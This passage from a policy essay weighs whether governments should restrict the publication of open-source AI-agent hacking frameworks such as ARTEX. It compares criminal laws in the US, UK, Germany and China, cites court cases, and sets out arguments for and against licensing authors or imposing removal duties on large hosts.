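| Germany | Preparing a data offence | Program's purpose must be to commit such an offence | 2 years |
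| China | Providing tools for intrusion | Tool must be specially for intrusion, or the supplier must know of the recipient's crime | 7 years in the gravest cases |

American prosecutors have won cases against suppliers who courted criminals. Taylor Huddleston of Arkansas sold NanoCore, a program for controlling other people's computers, to members of a hacking forum. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and was sentenced to 33 months in prison. But a supplier does not aid and abet crimes merely by knowing that some users will commit them. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided and abetted illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers when they knew some were breaking the law. The maintainer of the test repository has an even stronger defence than the gun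 makers did, because he or she charges nothing and does not know the users.

The maintainer would have more to worry about in Britain, where section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act covers someone who supplies a program "believing that it is likely" to be used for an offence. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the supplier circulated the tool to a closed, vetted list of professionals or posted it openly. Open posting therefore counts against the author under British criminal law, even though it frees the author from control under American export law. Prosecutors should also consider whether the tool has wide legitimate use, which would help an established project more than a new one.

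In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the country's offence does not cover dual-use tools merely because criminals could use them. The offence applies only if the author made the program for criminal use.

China has the broadest rules, and they apply directly to the authors in both withdrawals. It has the criminal offence, and its 2021 regulations on software vulnerabilities also forbid anyone to publish programs made specifically to exploit flaws in ways that endanger network security. ARTEX's author could argue that the software was for authorised testing. No public record shows that Chinese officials ordered either withdrawal, but a developer in China has more reason than an American one to take down a tool once newspapers link it to crimes.

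### The case for a new control

Supporters of a new control can argue that delay is valuable even if some copies get through, because defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability. For models, the length of that delay can be estimated from how far open models trail the leading ones. In July 2026, according to CyberScoop, the UK's AI Security Institute put open and foreign models four to seven months behind the leading American ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, measured cyber ability specifically. Six months is long compared with the few weeks ARTEX took to go from release to criminal use. The delay helps only if defenders get early access and use it, as Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to trusted organisations intended.

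But that gap concerns models, and a rule about publishing frameworks would not preserve it. The argument for controlling frameworks has to assume that the code around the model also makes a large difference. Anthropic does expect this code to become what distinguishes dangerous attackers. It points to an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025, in which the attackers used fairly ordinary techniques but had an AI agent coordinate them.

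This is good evidence that frameworks matter but weaker evidence for controlling their publication, because those attackers had built their own. A publication rule would mainly restrain people who could not build a framework themselves. The FBI's alert suggests there are many such people, since it describes users with minimal technical skill running complex attacks on several targets at once.

The second argument is deterrence. Autumn-27 and ThreatBook withdrew their projects without any known order to do so, which suggests that authors with a reputation to protect respond to pressure. A clear legal duty might make them act earlier, or keep the most dangerous module out of the first release. Fork maintainers are less likely to respond, and at least one has already refused.

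A duty on large distributors looks like the most practical form of control. Congress could require hosts above a certain size to disable a project and its forks when an agency shows that attackers are using it in a current campaign. The law could set a short deadline and provide for quick court review. This would be much narrower than licensing every author, and would place the burden on companies with lawyers and staff. It would still restrict the distribution of speech, so the agency should have to prove its case to a judge, as the film studios did in *Corley*.

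ARTEX also shows the weak point in this proposal. The FBI issued its alert 110 days after the release and five weeks after the author had withdrawn the code. A duty that depended on official evidence of misuse would have started long after the forks had spread. To intervene earlier, the agency would have to act on reports from security companies within days, when the evidence is weaker and the risk of removing a legitimate tool is higher.

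### The case against it

Defenders use the same tools. John Hopper of the security company SpecterOps told CyberScoop that the longer an agent works without help, the more agents one operator can run, and that this is very valuable to defenders. A town or hospital that cannot afford a professional testing team could use a free framework to find its own weak points. Export rules rely on checking customers, so they are particularly bad at distinguishing these users from attackers.

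Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator who now heads an industry group that shares information about threats, told CyberScoop that controls are not delaying adversaries by "five to ten years" and that he was not sure a small setback for them was worth the effect on law-abiding defenders. He was talking about models, but his doubt applies more strongly to frameworks, because equivalent ones are already public. Three of the frameworks that Resecurity compared performed almost equally well, so an attacker who lost one could switch to another the same day.

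Foreign developers would keep publishing if the United States banned it. Such a ban would not have stopped ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI or CAIRN. All three came from China, and the links that give the United States jurisdiction over a foreign author are weak when the code is public. The ban would have bound American authors, whose projects are the easiest for American researchers to examine and for American officials to discuss with their developers. BIS followed similar reasoning in 2011 when it gave up control of some encryption programs that anyone could already download.

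Supporters can fairly reply that China has proposed controls of its own, and that similar rules in both countries would cover many of the leading projects. But the Chinese draft leaves out technology that is already public, so for now it is more likely to slow new Chinese releases than to remove old ones.

The harm to research, which commenters also raised against BIS's 2015 intrusion-software proposal, is harder to measure. A researcher who is unsure about the law may keep a finding private, and nobody can count reports that were never written. This objection is strongest against a licence requirement for publishing. It is much weaker against a removal order, because an author who posted a tool lawfully would risk losing a web page rather than going to prison.

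On the evidence from ARTEX, a licensing rule for authors would burden American researchers considerably and barely hinder the people attacking banks. A narrow removal duty is easier to justify, but only for the first days after a release, and only if Congress accepts that other copies will remain. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand intelligence agencies expected advanced hacking models to be publicly available within months, so defenders also have to prepare for attackers who already have both the framework and the model. In its alerts, the FBI urges organisations to harden exposed systems and cloud accounts.
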